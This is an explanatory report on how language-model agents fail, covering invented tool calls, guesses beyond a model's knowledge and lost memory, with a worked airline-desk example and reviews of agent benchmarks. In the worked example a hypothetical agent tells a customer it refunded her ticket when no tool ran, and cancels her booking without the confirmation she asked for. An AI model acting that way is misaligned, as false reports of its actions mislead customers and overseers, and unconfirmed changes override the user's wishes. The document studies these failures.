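# How language-model agents fail: limits of knowledge, invented actions and lost memory

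## How a language-model agent works and where it can fail

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model work on a task in steps. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Companies use these agents mostly to write software and to answer customers. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a September 2025 engineering post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

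An agent can make every mistake a chatbot makes, and because it also acts, it can cancel a booking or delete a file by mistake. It may act as if the model had knowledge that it lacks. It may invent an action or a fact about its actions. It may also lose or misuse information it once had. All three failures result from how agents work.

### Model, window, tool, scaffold

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. In Codex, each query is independent of earlier ones, so when a conversation continues, the software sends the earlier conversation again with the new message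 at the end.

The context window limits this resending. It is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one query, counting both input and output. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls while working on a single request. Every call and every result takes up room in the window.

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. For a weather question, the model might output the function name `get_weather` and the argument "San Francisco, CA". Software then runs the function and puts the answer, "15 degrees", into the next prompt. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Even if the model describes sending an email, no email is sent unless a tool sends it.

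The scaffold (OpenAI calls it the "harness") is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the prompt, gives the model a list of tools, runs the tool calls, adds the results to the history, and shortens that history when the context window fills. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

In Bolin's account, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates this message the same way it generates all its other text. The loop he describes has no step that compares the message with the record of what ran.

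### Once round the loop

One example of an agent's job is the airline service desk simulated in *τ-bench*, a public test of agents (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The simulation has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a written policy and a set of functions for the agent to call. A second language model plays the customer. The functions can book, change and cancel reservations, send a compensation certificate or pass the customer to a human. There is no refund function. At this airline, a refund follows from a cancellation and reaches the original payment method in five to seven business days. The successor test, τ²-bench, has no refund function either, according to the list in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026).

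Suppose a customer writes to this airline to ask for a refund. She bought an economy ticket three days ago without travel insurance, and her plans have changed. In this first message, she also tells the agent to ask her before changing anything in her booking. (In τ-bench, the airline imposes that rule.) Suppose also that the airline has left its cancellation rules out of the agent's prompt.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The world has a true state $s_t$ at step $t$, here the airline's database and the customer's actual wishes. The agent never sees $s_t$ directly. It works from a substitute, in these steps:

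1. Belief. $b_t$ is the agent's picture of the situation, and $g$ is the goal. In practice $b_t$ need not sit in a file anywhere; it amounts to whatever the model makes of the text in its context window. At the start it holds a customer, an economy booking and a request for money.
2. Plan. $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$: from the belief and the goal, the model produces a plan for the next action, for instance "look up the reservation".
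3. Act. $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$: the model turns the plan into an action, usually a tool call. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, since actions do not always work.
4. Observe. $o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t)$: the agent receives a partial view of the new state, such as the reservation record that the function returns.
5. Update. $m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$: the action and the observation go into the memory $m$. Then a second function, $L_B$, works out the new belief $b_{t+1}$ from the old belief, the updated memory, the action, the observation and a reward $r_t$, and the loop starts again.

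The reward is a number that rates the action. An airline agent at work normally gets no reward after each step, and τ-bench gives its only score after the conversation ends. The agent therefore has to form its belief from memory and observation.

In these formulas, the true state $s_t$ is not an input to the plan or the action, so an agent with a wrong belief will plan sensibly for a situation that does not exist. The belief $b_t$ is also an input to $Z$, so the agent interprets new results using what it already believes, and a wrong belief can survive a result that should have corrected it.

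### Three failures in one conversation

The agent looks up the reservation and must decide whether a three-day-old economy ticket is refundable. Under Yao and colleagues' rules, it is not. Customers can cancel any ticket within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy passenger needs travel insurance, which covers only health and weather reasons. But the prompt doesn't include these rules. The model, whose training text probably included the terms of many airlines, writes that economy tickets are refundable within seven days, in a sentence as fluent as a correct one.

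This is a failure at the knowledge boundary, the line between what a model can and cannot reliably get right (an older survey uses the phrase in another sense). The agent would have done better to abstain, that is, to decline to answer or act, or to ask, because it lacked the knowledge it needed. It had a function for transferring the customer to a human, and the airline's policy in τ-bench forbids agents to give information that didn't come from the user or the tools.

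Yao and colleagues showed where this boundary lay for one model by removing the written policy from the prompt of an agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On shop-assistant tasks, where the rules are close to common sense, the agent's success rate fell from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent. On airline tasks, it fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent. A model can guess that a shop takes back an unwanted lamp, but not how many free bags a silver member gets in basic economy. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date, but a model still can't work out from general ability what one company wrote in its rule book.

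The agent now plans to pay a refund but has no function for doing so. It may then produce a hallucinated action, which takes one of three forms.

The agent may call a function that does not exist, such as `issue_refund`. A scaffold that checks function names will reject the call and can put an error message into the next prompt. The failure delays the task but is easy to see. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a similar case, in which a call lacks a required argument. The developer returns a message marked as an error, and Claude retries two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

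The agent may also call a real function with a made-up value, such as a reservation number that nobody gave it. Anthropic offers a strict mode that guarantees that arguments have the right form, but an invented number in the right form would still pass. If that number belonged to another passenger, the function would run on that passenger's booking.

In the third form, the agent makes no tool call but writes, "I have refunded your ticket, please allow five to seven business days." Because no tool ran, this is a silent failure, one that produces no error message, so the run looks successful. The customer has no way to check, because she sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

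τ-bench's scoring rule would not necessarily penalise the false refund claim either. Yao and colleagues compute the score as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. In this case the agent should refuse the refund, so the database should stay unchanged, and it does stay unchanged if the agent only claims to have issued one. The agent therefore gets full marks unless it omitted a required piece of information. *AppSci-Bench*, published in November 2026, includes 50 scored airline cases from τ²-bench and keeps the same reward. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but its judgement does not affect the score.

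The customer's first instruction, to ask before making a change, still applies, but it now lies far back in a window filled with flight searches, records and error messages. Anthropic reports that models recall information from the context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, though the decline is gradual and varies between models. The instruction may therefore be in the window but have no effect on the next action. It may also be gone. When the history grows too long, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces it with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the agent can continue. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance shows only later. The instruction to ask first is such a detail, because it matters only when the agent is about to make a change.

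So the agent calls `cancel_reservation` without asking. The function does not check the airline's conditions, and the cancellation goes through. The customer loses a seat she might well have kept if she had known her fare was not refundable.

Memory decay, the third failure, covers the loss, neglect or corruption of information the agent once had, whether during a run or between runs. The τ-bench score is a weak measure here too, because, as Yao and colleagues concede, an agent can earn full marks for a change the user never confirmed, provided it was the right change.

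### How one failure leads to the next

In the example, the agent's guess about the fare rule led to the rest of the failure. If the agent had abstained, it would have had no reason to look for a refund function. After the function it invented returned an error, cancelling the ticket was the closest available action that worked. The cancellation returned a record marked "cancelled", which an agent that already believes the ticket is refundable can easily read as proof that the refund was paid.

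An agent's false belief can outlast the conversation. Many agents keep an external memory, made up of notes, files or databases outside the context window that the agent writes to and reads from. If this agent saves the note "refund paid", a new conversation next week will start from that note, and the agent will assure the customer that her money is on its way. In the notation, a false $b_t$ has produced a false entry in $m_{t+1}$, which then produces false beliefs in later runs. Unlike this note, a stale memory was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is, like a departure time that the airline has since changed.

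Memory loss can also come first. Suppose the agent had looked up the correct fare rule early on and compaction had then dropped it. The agent would again be outside its knowledge boundary, with nothing in its prompt to show that it had once known the rule, and it might guess. Lin and colleagues call this build-up of errors over many steps an open problem, because most of the studies they surveyed looked for errors within a single pass through the loop.

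### A wider definition, and a narrower one

In research on language models, a hallucination is fluent text that is false or that departs from its source. Lin and colleagues extend the term to agents, defining "agent hallucinations" as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that arise from overconfident behaviour in any part of the loop. They sort these hallucinations into five types by the stage at which they occur.

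| Type | What goes wrong | Lin and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The plan looks plausible but is illogical or has no support | Asked for a restaurant suitable for elderly guests, the agent picks one that specialises in very spicy food |
| Execution | The agent claims to have completed a step that it did not complete, picks a wrong or non-existent tool, or fills in wrong arguments | The agent calls `get_kyoto_travel_info`, which does not exist |
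| Perception | The agent's observation does not match the environment | A chair stands to the right of a bookshelf, and the agent places it to the left |
| Memorisation | The agent retrieves the wrong memory or updates its memory wrongly | Told to cancel tomorrow morning's meetings, the agent clears the whole day |
| Communication | Agents pass inaccurate or made-up information to one another | "Code review" becomes "cold review", then "gold review", then "old review" |

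This account of hallucination is useful for finding where an agent might fail, but as a definition it covers almost any confident error. The spicy restaurant example is a misunderstanding, and the chair example is a mistake of vision. Lin and colleagues say that hallucinations, unlike other errors, often arise spontaneously within the agent's own processes. But their list of causes includes distorted camera lenses and poorly written tool documentation, which are outside the agent.

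The types are also hard to apply from a transcript alone. The cancellation would count as a memorisation hallucination if a summary had dropped the customer's instruction, but as a reasoning hallucination if the instruction was still in the window and the model gave too much weight to recent text. The transcript may not show which happened. Other classifications group failures differently, some by whether the model, the scaffold or the test was at fault.

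"Hallucinated action" therefore has a narrower meaning here: a call to a tool that does not exist, a call with made-up values, or a claim to have done something that was not done. Someone with the full trajectory and the list of tools can usually check for each one without having to explain what happened inside the model. Memory decay and guesses beyond the knowledge boundary keep their own names, even where Lin and colleagues would call them hallucinations.

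This report does not cover failures that attackers cause, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. It also does not cover deliberate rule-breaking, in which an agent has the rule in its context and works around it to reach its goal.

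## The first agents and the first lists of their faults, 2022–2023

In 2022, a language model usually could not look up a fact it did not know, and it often made one up. The researchers who built the first agents hoped to fix this with search tools, which would supply the missing facts, and external memory, which would hold whatever did not fit in the context window. Both helped, but the same researchers also reported agents that invented facts, failed to retrieve memories, or repeated a step over and over.

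### Looking facts up

One common way to get better answers at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The facts in that reasoning come from the model's training, so an invented fact in the first line can ruin the rest. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let the model stop and consult Wikipedia partway through. (Yao later led the work on τ-bench as well.)

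ReAct gave Google's PaLM-540B a prompt with a few hand-written examples and left the model unchanged. Each example repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation, and the model continues the pattern on a new question. The model can take three actions. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page does not exist. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string. `finish[answer]` ends the run. To find which of two magazines is older, the model might write that it needs both founding dates, search for the first magazine, note "1844" from the result, search for the second, note "1989", compare the dates and finish.

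In Yao and colleagues' notation, the agent's context at step $t$ is $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of observations and actions so far. An ordinary agent picks its next action from a set $\mathcal{A}$, such as the three Wikipedia commands. ReAct enlarges that set to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is all possible text. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. It only joins the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where it stays for the model to read at later steps, even if it is wrong.

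The look-ups raised the score on one test but not on another. On Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct judged 60.9 per cent correctly, compared with 56.3 per cent for chain-of-thought. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4 per cent, slightly below chain-of-thought's 29.4 per cent.

To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method.

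| | With look-ups (ReAct) | Reasoning only (chain-of-thought) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** that rested on invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Wrong answers:** invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| **Wrong answers:** faulty reasoning, including endless repetition | 47% | 16% |
| **Wrong answers:** the search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| **Wrong answers:** correct in substance, but not in the expected wording | 29% | 28% |

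The drop from 56 per cent to zero made the case for tools, but these figures are shares of the wrong answers, and the two methods were wrong about equally often. If the samples are representative, and if answers that were correct in substance don't count as failures, each method failed on about 51 per cent of all the questions. The look-ups changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Chain-of-thought often made up facts, while ReAct got stuck, or searched for the wrong thing and could not recover.

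The zero also comes from only 50 runs, and 6 per cent of ReAct's right answers still relied on something the model had made up. Checking only the answers would not have revealed this.

Yao and colleagues got their best results by combining both methods, with a rule for switching between them. In one version, the model first answers a question 21 times from its own knowledge. If no single answer appears in at least half of the attempts, the agent searches Wikipedia. This was an early attempt to detect the limits of a model's knowledge from inconsistency in its answers. This version raised the scores to 34.2 per cent on HotpotQA and 64.6 per cent on Fever.

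The thoughts helped in longer tasks too. In ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores, ReAct completed 71 per cent of games with its best prompt, compared with 45 per cent for the best prompt without thoughts. Without thoughts, the agent lost track of the state of the house. In one game it kept acting as if there were a pepper shaker in the sink when there was none, which Yao and colleagues called "hallucinating actions". Tests designed to catch invented tool calls came later.

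It is disputed whether the thoughts produce the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that performance improved in tasks like ALFWorld because the worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task. Small changes to those examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. This criticism concerns sequences of actions in a game, so it doesn't undo the hand count on Wikipedia questions. People also kept using the loop. In *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), a test of ten models, ReAct was still the main way of running the agents, alongside the tool calling that model makers had by then built in.

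### Choosing what to remember

Agents also needed to remember their own past, which they could not look up on Wikipedia. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) worked on this problem with a simulated village called Smallville, where a version of ChatGPT played 25 characters for two days of game time. The characters planned their days, chatted and passed on news. Their full history did not fit in the model's context window, and summarizing it led to bland answers, so the researchers built an external memory.

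They called it the memory stream. It is a list of plain-English records ("The refrigerator is empty"), each with the time of its creation and the time the agent last retrieved it. The agent also writes its plans into the stream, along with "reflections", which are general conclusions that the model draws from recent records two or three times a day. When the agent has to act or speak, the software gives every record a score and puts the highest-scoring ones that fit into the prompt:

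$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

- Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the record.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it creates the record. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
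- Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and computes the cosine of the angle between them.

The software then rescales each of the three scores using $(x - \min)/(\max - \min)$, so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights $\alpha$ to 1.

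Here is an example with illustrative numbers. Someone asks the agent that plays Tom, one of the villagers, whether there will be a Valentine's Day party. One record in its stream is an invitation, "Isabella is holding a Valentine's Day party", last retrieved 40 hours ago. Another is an appointment, "Tom will discuss the election with Isabella at the party", last retrieved two hours ago. Across the whole stream, raw recency runs from 0.786 (last retrieved 48 hours ago) to 1, importance from 1 to 9, and relevance from 0.50 to 0.90.

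| | Invitation, raw | Invitation, rescaled | Appointment, raw | Appointment, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.818 | 0.15 | 0.990 | 0.95 |
| Importance | 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **Score** | | **1.65** | | **2.20** |

The appointment scores higher than the invitation, even though the invitation answers the question and the appointment only presupposes the party. The rescaling causes this. Raw recency barely falls over two days, so the values for all the records lie in a narrow range, and rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 widens the gap between the two records from 0.17 to 0.80. With raw recency, the invitation would have scored higher, by 2.32 to 2.24. If the prompt has room for both records, the ranking does no harm. If other records with scores above 1.65 fill the space, the invitation is left out. Retrieving a record also resets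 its recency, so the appointment is now more likely to be retrieved again, while the invitation's recency keeps falling.

A very similar failure occurred in Smallville. When the researchers asked about the party, the agent playing Tom was not sure there was one, but remembered that it had to discuss the election with Isabella there, "if one is happening". Park and colleagues report that the agent had retrieved the record of the appointment but not the one in which Tom heard about the party. They do not attribute the miss to a particular part of the score. In another interview, the agent playing Rajiv said it had not followed the local election closely, even though it had heard about a candidate.

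An agent could also retrieve the right memory and still give a wrong answer. The agent playing Isabella correctly recalled that a villager called Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. The agent playing Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The model had mixed a fact about the eighteenth-century economist, learned in training, into its memories of a fictional villager. Park and colleagues call such additions embellishments and say that agents rarely made up an experience from nothing. By the end, 8 of the 25 agents knew of Sam's candidacy and 13 knew of the party, and the researchers found a real conversation behind each claim. Only 6 of 453 answers about whether one villager knew another were hallucinations.

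Those counts cover simple questions, such as whether an agent knew of a person or an event. In the main evaluation, 100 people instead ranked interview answers by how believable they were. The full system ranked above versions without some or all of the memory, and above answers that human workers wrote in character. Believability is a fair test for characters in a game, but it tests memory poorly because a small invented detail can make an answer more believable.

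According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the scoring scheme, though developers have since tried many other designs.

### Going round in circles

Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was the first agent that many people outside research tried. The user typed a goal, and the program used GPT-4 to break it into smaller tasks and work through them, browsing the web and saving files without further instructions. AutoGPT soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

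Users found that AutoGPT often got stuck repeating the same small task. Developers attributed this to the agent having no usable record of what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly blamed the finite context window. The repetition was also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input, so repeating a step with a 6,000-token prompt 50 times cost at least $9 for input alone. Avram Piltch, who reviewed AutoGPT for the website Tom's Hardware, complained that it did not ask questions when a request was unclear.

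This evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the memory explanation is plausible because Park and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale. When they gave the model only a character's background and the time of day, the character ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. They fixed this by storing a plan for the day.

Lost memory can't be the whole explanation for the repetition. The ReAct agent also repeated its own thoughts and actions, even though its earlier steps were still in the prompt. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was their method of generating text, which always took the most probable next token.

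### Counting how runs ended

By the summer of 2023 there were many agents but no common way to compare them. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments. Three involved code or data: a Linux command line, a database, and a knowledge graph (a large network of linked facts). Three were games: a card game between teams of fish, riddles that the agent solves by asking yes-or-no questions, and the household chores of ALFWorld. The last two were web shopping and web browsing. The prompts followed ReAct's pattern of a thought and then an action.

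GPT-4 came first in six of AgentBench's eight environments and completed 78 per cent of the household tasks, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of practical usefulness. It managed 42.4 per cent at the command line and 29.0 per cent in web browsing, and most of the other models did far worse. These scores are now dated, since AgentBench's problems took an estimated 5 to 50 turns each, while Codex may now make hundreds of tool calls.

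The more lasting part of the work is its record of how the runs ended. A run could finish normally, or it could end because the agent ignored the required format, chose an action that the environment did not allow, reached the limit on turns, or overflowed the context window. The turn-limit category also covered agents that kept repeating themselves.

| Share of runs (%) | Finished normally | Wrong format | Action not allowed | Turn limit or repetition | Context overflow |
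|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Riddles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household chores | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

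"Action not allowed" is the failure here closest to a hallucinated action. In the household game, the agent has to pick from a set of permitted actions at each turn, and in 64.1 per cent of runs it wrote something else. The test itself caused part of the format problem, because the database environment checked the format strictly and allowed no retries.

The runs in the first column finished normally, but they did not necessarily succeed. At the command line, 75.0 per cent of runs finished normally, but Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 10.8 per cent over all 27 models. If both figures cover the same runs, about 64 per cent of runs finished normally with the wrong result, which would make these silent failures the most common outcome in that environment. In the household game the two figures almost match, at 13.1 and 13.0 per cent, presumably because that game ends normally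 only once the chore is done. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) has a similar list of endings but counts a wrong answer in the right format as a type of failure.

The last column can also mislead. It is nearly empty because the scaffold deleted old messages before they could overflow the context window. Once a conversation passed 3,500 tokens, the scaffold kept the opening instruction, dropped the oldest exchanges after it and added a notice of how many messages were missing, a crude form of compaction with no summary. Only two older models with very small windows ever overflowed. Liu and colleagues attribute the many runs that hit the turn limit to weak reasoning and decision-making. Some of those agents may instead have repeated steps because the scaffold had deleted the record of them, as AutoGPT's users suspected of their own agents. The five categories can't settle this because they describe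 only how a run stopped.

### Two meanings of "knowledge boundary"

Researchers also began to list the faults of agents in general. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) first came out in August 2023, before the journal version. It divides an agent into four modules, for role, memory, planning and action, and adopts the Smallville formula as the general form of memory retrieval. Wang and colleagues list hallucination among the open challenges. They warn that an agent's wrong answer could spoil a scientific experiment or, if the experiment is hazardous, endanger people, so users need enough expertise to be cautious.

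They also list the "knowledge boundary", the problem that a model may have information that the person it is imitating would lack. Many early agents, like the villagers of Smallville, were supposed to imitate ordinary people. Suppose a researcher wants to simulate how people choose films. A real viewer picks a film without having seen it, but the model's training data may have included the plot and reviews. If the model bases its choice on that information, the simulation is wrong, even if the information is accurate.

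*Surveying the MLLM Landscape* (2024), a review of 58 surveys on models that handle images and sound as well as text, uses "knowledge boundaries" in nearly the opposite sense. There the phrase means the trouble agents have in specialised or little-explored fields, where they know too little. The review credits this point to two earlier surveys, including the one by Wang and colleagues, who had been worried about agents knowing too much. It also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities when it learns something new, a different problem from memory decay.

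From here on, "knowledge boundary" has the later meaning, as in the airline example. The two problems need different remedies. An agent imitating a film-goer must act as if it had never heard of the film, whereas the airline agent must find the missing fare rules or abstain.

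## Calls to tools that do not exist or with invented values, 2023–2026

Of the hallucinated actions in the airline example, calls to invented functions have become rare in strong models when the prompt lists every available tool. Calls with invented values have been harder to eliminate because software can check a function name against a list but often has nothing to check a value against.

### How a model writes a call

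The scaffold describes each tool to the model in a schema, a short text in the prompt with the function's name, its purpose, its arguments and their types. Here is a simplified one for the airline agent:

```
search_flights: lists the flights between two airports on one day
  origin       text, required
  destination  text, required
  date         date, required
```

The model then writes the call the way it writes any other text, one token at a time. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the call, the probability of the whole call is

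$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The schema is part of $x$, so it makes the right tokens more probable, but ordinary generation does not restrict the next token to those the schema allows. The model's training text contained many functions with names like `find_flights` and `get_flights`, so these names keep some probability even if the prompt lists only `search_flights`.

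Models invent missing values for a similar reason. Once a model has written `date=`, the next tokens will probably be the digits of a date, and a question to the customer is very unlikely. To ask for the date, the model would have had to start a question instead of a call.

| Customer's request | Agent's call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from Boston to Denver on 12 March 2027 | `search_flights(origin="BOS", destination="DEN", date="2027-03-12")` | Correct |
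| The same | `find_flights(origin="BOS", destination="DEN", date="2027-03-12")` | Invented function name |
| The same | `search_flights(from_city="BOS", to_city="DEN", date="2027-03-12")` | Invented argument names |
| Flights from Boston to Denver, with no date | `search_flights(origin="BOS", destination="DEN", date="2027-03-12")` | Invented value |
| "What time did you say the first flight leaves?" | `search_flights(origin="BOS", destination="DEN", date="2027-03-12")` | Needless call, since the answer is already in the conversation |

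A scaffold that compares calls with the schema will catch the invented function name and the invented argument names. The call with the invented date is identical to the correct one, so only the conversation shows that it is wrong. The needless call isn't a hallucinated action, because its tool and values are real. *ToolFailBench* (2026) counts needless calls as a separate failure type. They waste time and can do damage if the function changes something.

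### Functions recalled from memory

In early 2023, developers often asked models for calls without showing them any schema. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models then invented functions. The study used the documentation of 1,645 APIs (functions that one program offers to others) from three public libraries of machine-learning models. Each call loaded one model, and GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each API. When asked for a way to turn recorded speech into text using the Torch Hub library, GPT-4 proposed a model that does not exist.

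Patil and colleagues used software to turn each answer into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's parts, and look for a matching API in the collection. Running the code would have been a poor test because more than 40 of the available models can classify images, so many answers are acceptable. In `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, the software matched the function, the repository and the model name, and ignored `pretrained`, which is optional. The researchers counted an answer with no match as a hallucination and a real API that was wrong for the request as an ordinary error.

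They also tried adding a page of documentation to the prompt, either the top result from BM25, a standard keyword search, or the page known to be correct.

| GPT-4's answers (%) | Correct | Invented API | Real API, wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch Hub, no documentation | 38.7 | 36.6 | 24.7 |
| Torch Hub, page found by keyword search | 35.5 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Torch Hub, right page | 66.1 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
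| TensorFlow Hub, no documentation | 18.2 | 78.7 | 3.1 |
| TensorFlow Hub, page found by keyword search | 34.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 |
| TensorFlow Hub, right page | 55.9 | 38.0 | 6.1 |

On Torch Hub, the keyword search removed most of the invented API calls but didn't produce any more correct answers. GPT-4 instead copied real APIs from the wrong pages. On questions about Wikipedia, ReAct's look-ups similarly changed the kind of mistake more than the number of mistakes.

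GPT-4's rate of 38.0 per cent invented calls for TensorFlow Hub is odd, since the right page was in the prompt and the older GPT-3.5 invented only 0.3 per cent under the same conditions. Some of the GPT-4 calls counted as invented may have been real ones written in a form that the matching could not handle.

Patil and colleagues also trained a small model, called Gorilla, on this documentation. With no documentation page in the prompt, it invented 7.0 per cent of its calls on Torch Hub and 5.4 per cent on TensorFlow Hub. But they divided the requests, not the APIs, between training and testing. Each API had ten requests, so Gorilla had probably seen most of the APIs during training. The result therefore shows that a model can memorise a catalogue, but gives little evidence about tools that are new to the model.

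### With the schema in the prompt

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (Patil et al., 2025) is a widely cited public ranking of models by the quality of their tool calls. In some of its test cases, no available function fits the request, and the right response is to make no call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, found that leading models do comparatively well on the leaderboard when choosing a function for a single request. Their scores fall substantially when they have to decide whether to make a call, keep track of a situation over several turns, or plan a long series of calls.

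Many models have a special mode for tool calls. In the leaderboard's cases with multiple functions, Albayaydh and colleagues report an average of about 77.5 wrong calls in that mode, against 21 when an ordinary prompt asked for the call, even though the special mode should produce cleaner output. They do not give the number of calls behind these averages, so error rates can't be calculated.

A ranking also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the mistakes into seven types, using 150 requests in ten areas such as films, patents and spaceflight. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean fewer errors.

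| Error type | Example | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | Looks up a film but not where to stream it | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| The same call repeated | | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong value, or a required one missing | `category='workplace'` for a user who wants jokes about food | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Invented argument name | `releasestart` for `startyear` | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Wrong type | The text `"True"` for the logical value `True` | 0.93 | 0.49 |
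| Invented function name | | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Wrong format | | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Kokane and colleagues calculate these scores for each request as $1 - e/N$, where $e$ is the number of faulty calls and $N$ is the number of steps the agent was allowed, even if it used fewer. They describe the scores as the share of calls without the error, but an agent that was allowed ten steps and made two calls, both to invented functions, would score 0.80. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a call goes wrong.

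GPT-4 completed 73 per cent of the requests and Llama 3 8B completed 27 per cent. Models trained for tool calls invented fewer function names than chat models. When Kokane and colleagues added requirements unrelated to the available tools, most models invented more function names. Models also confused functions with similar names. For example, they chose a function that searched patents by title when the user had also given a date and another function searched by both.

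If a call had a bad format, function name, argument name or type, the scaffold did not run it and returned a correction, such as a list of existing functions. Without these corrections, models often repeated the same mistake and completed fewer requests. The scaffold did not correct wrong values, so a mistaken call for workplace jokes would run and return workplace jokes.

### Filling the gap instead of asking

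Users often leave out values that a call needs. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real APIs. Of the faulty requests, 56.0 per cent lacked key information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17.3 per cent contained errors, 15.3 per cent asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3 per cent were ambiguous.

The researchers then put these four faults into 200 clear requests to make a test called NoisyToolBench. Software played the user, giving a prepared answer if the agent's question was close enough in meaning to the expected one and otherwise replying that it could not help. GPT-4o judged whether the resulting calls were right. In a check of 50 cases, the automatic evaluation was 90 per cent accurate against human judgements.

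Wang and colleagues compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with a prompt they called Ask-when-Needed. It instructs the model to check each request before calling a tool, ask about missing or incorrect details, and say so when no tool fits.

| Share of faulty requests (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information missing:** asked the right question, ordinary prompt | 52 | 24 | 0 |
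| Asked the right question, Ask-when-Needed | 90 | 54 | 78 |
| Made the right calls, ordinary prompt | 48 | 26 | 16 |
| Made the right calls, Ask-when-Needed | 58 | 50 | 54 |
| **No tool fits:** told the user so, ordinary prompt | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Told the user so, Ask-when-Needed | 92 | 88 | 40 |

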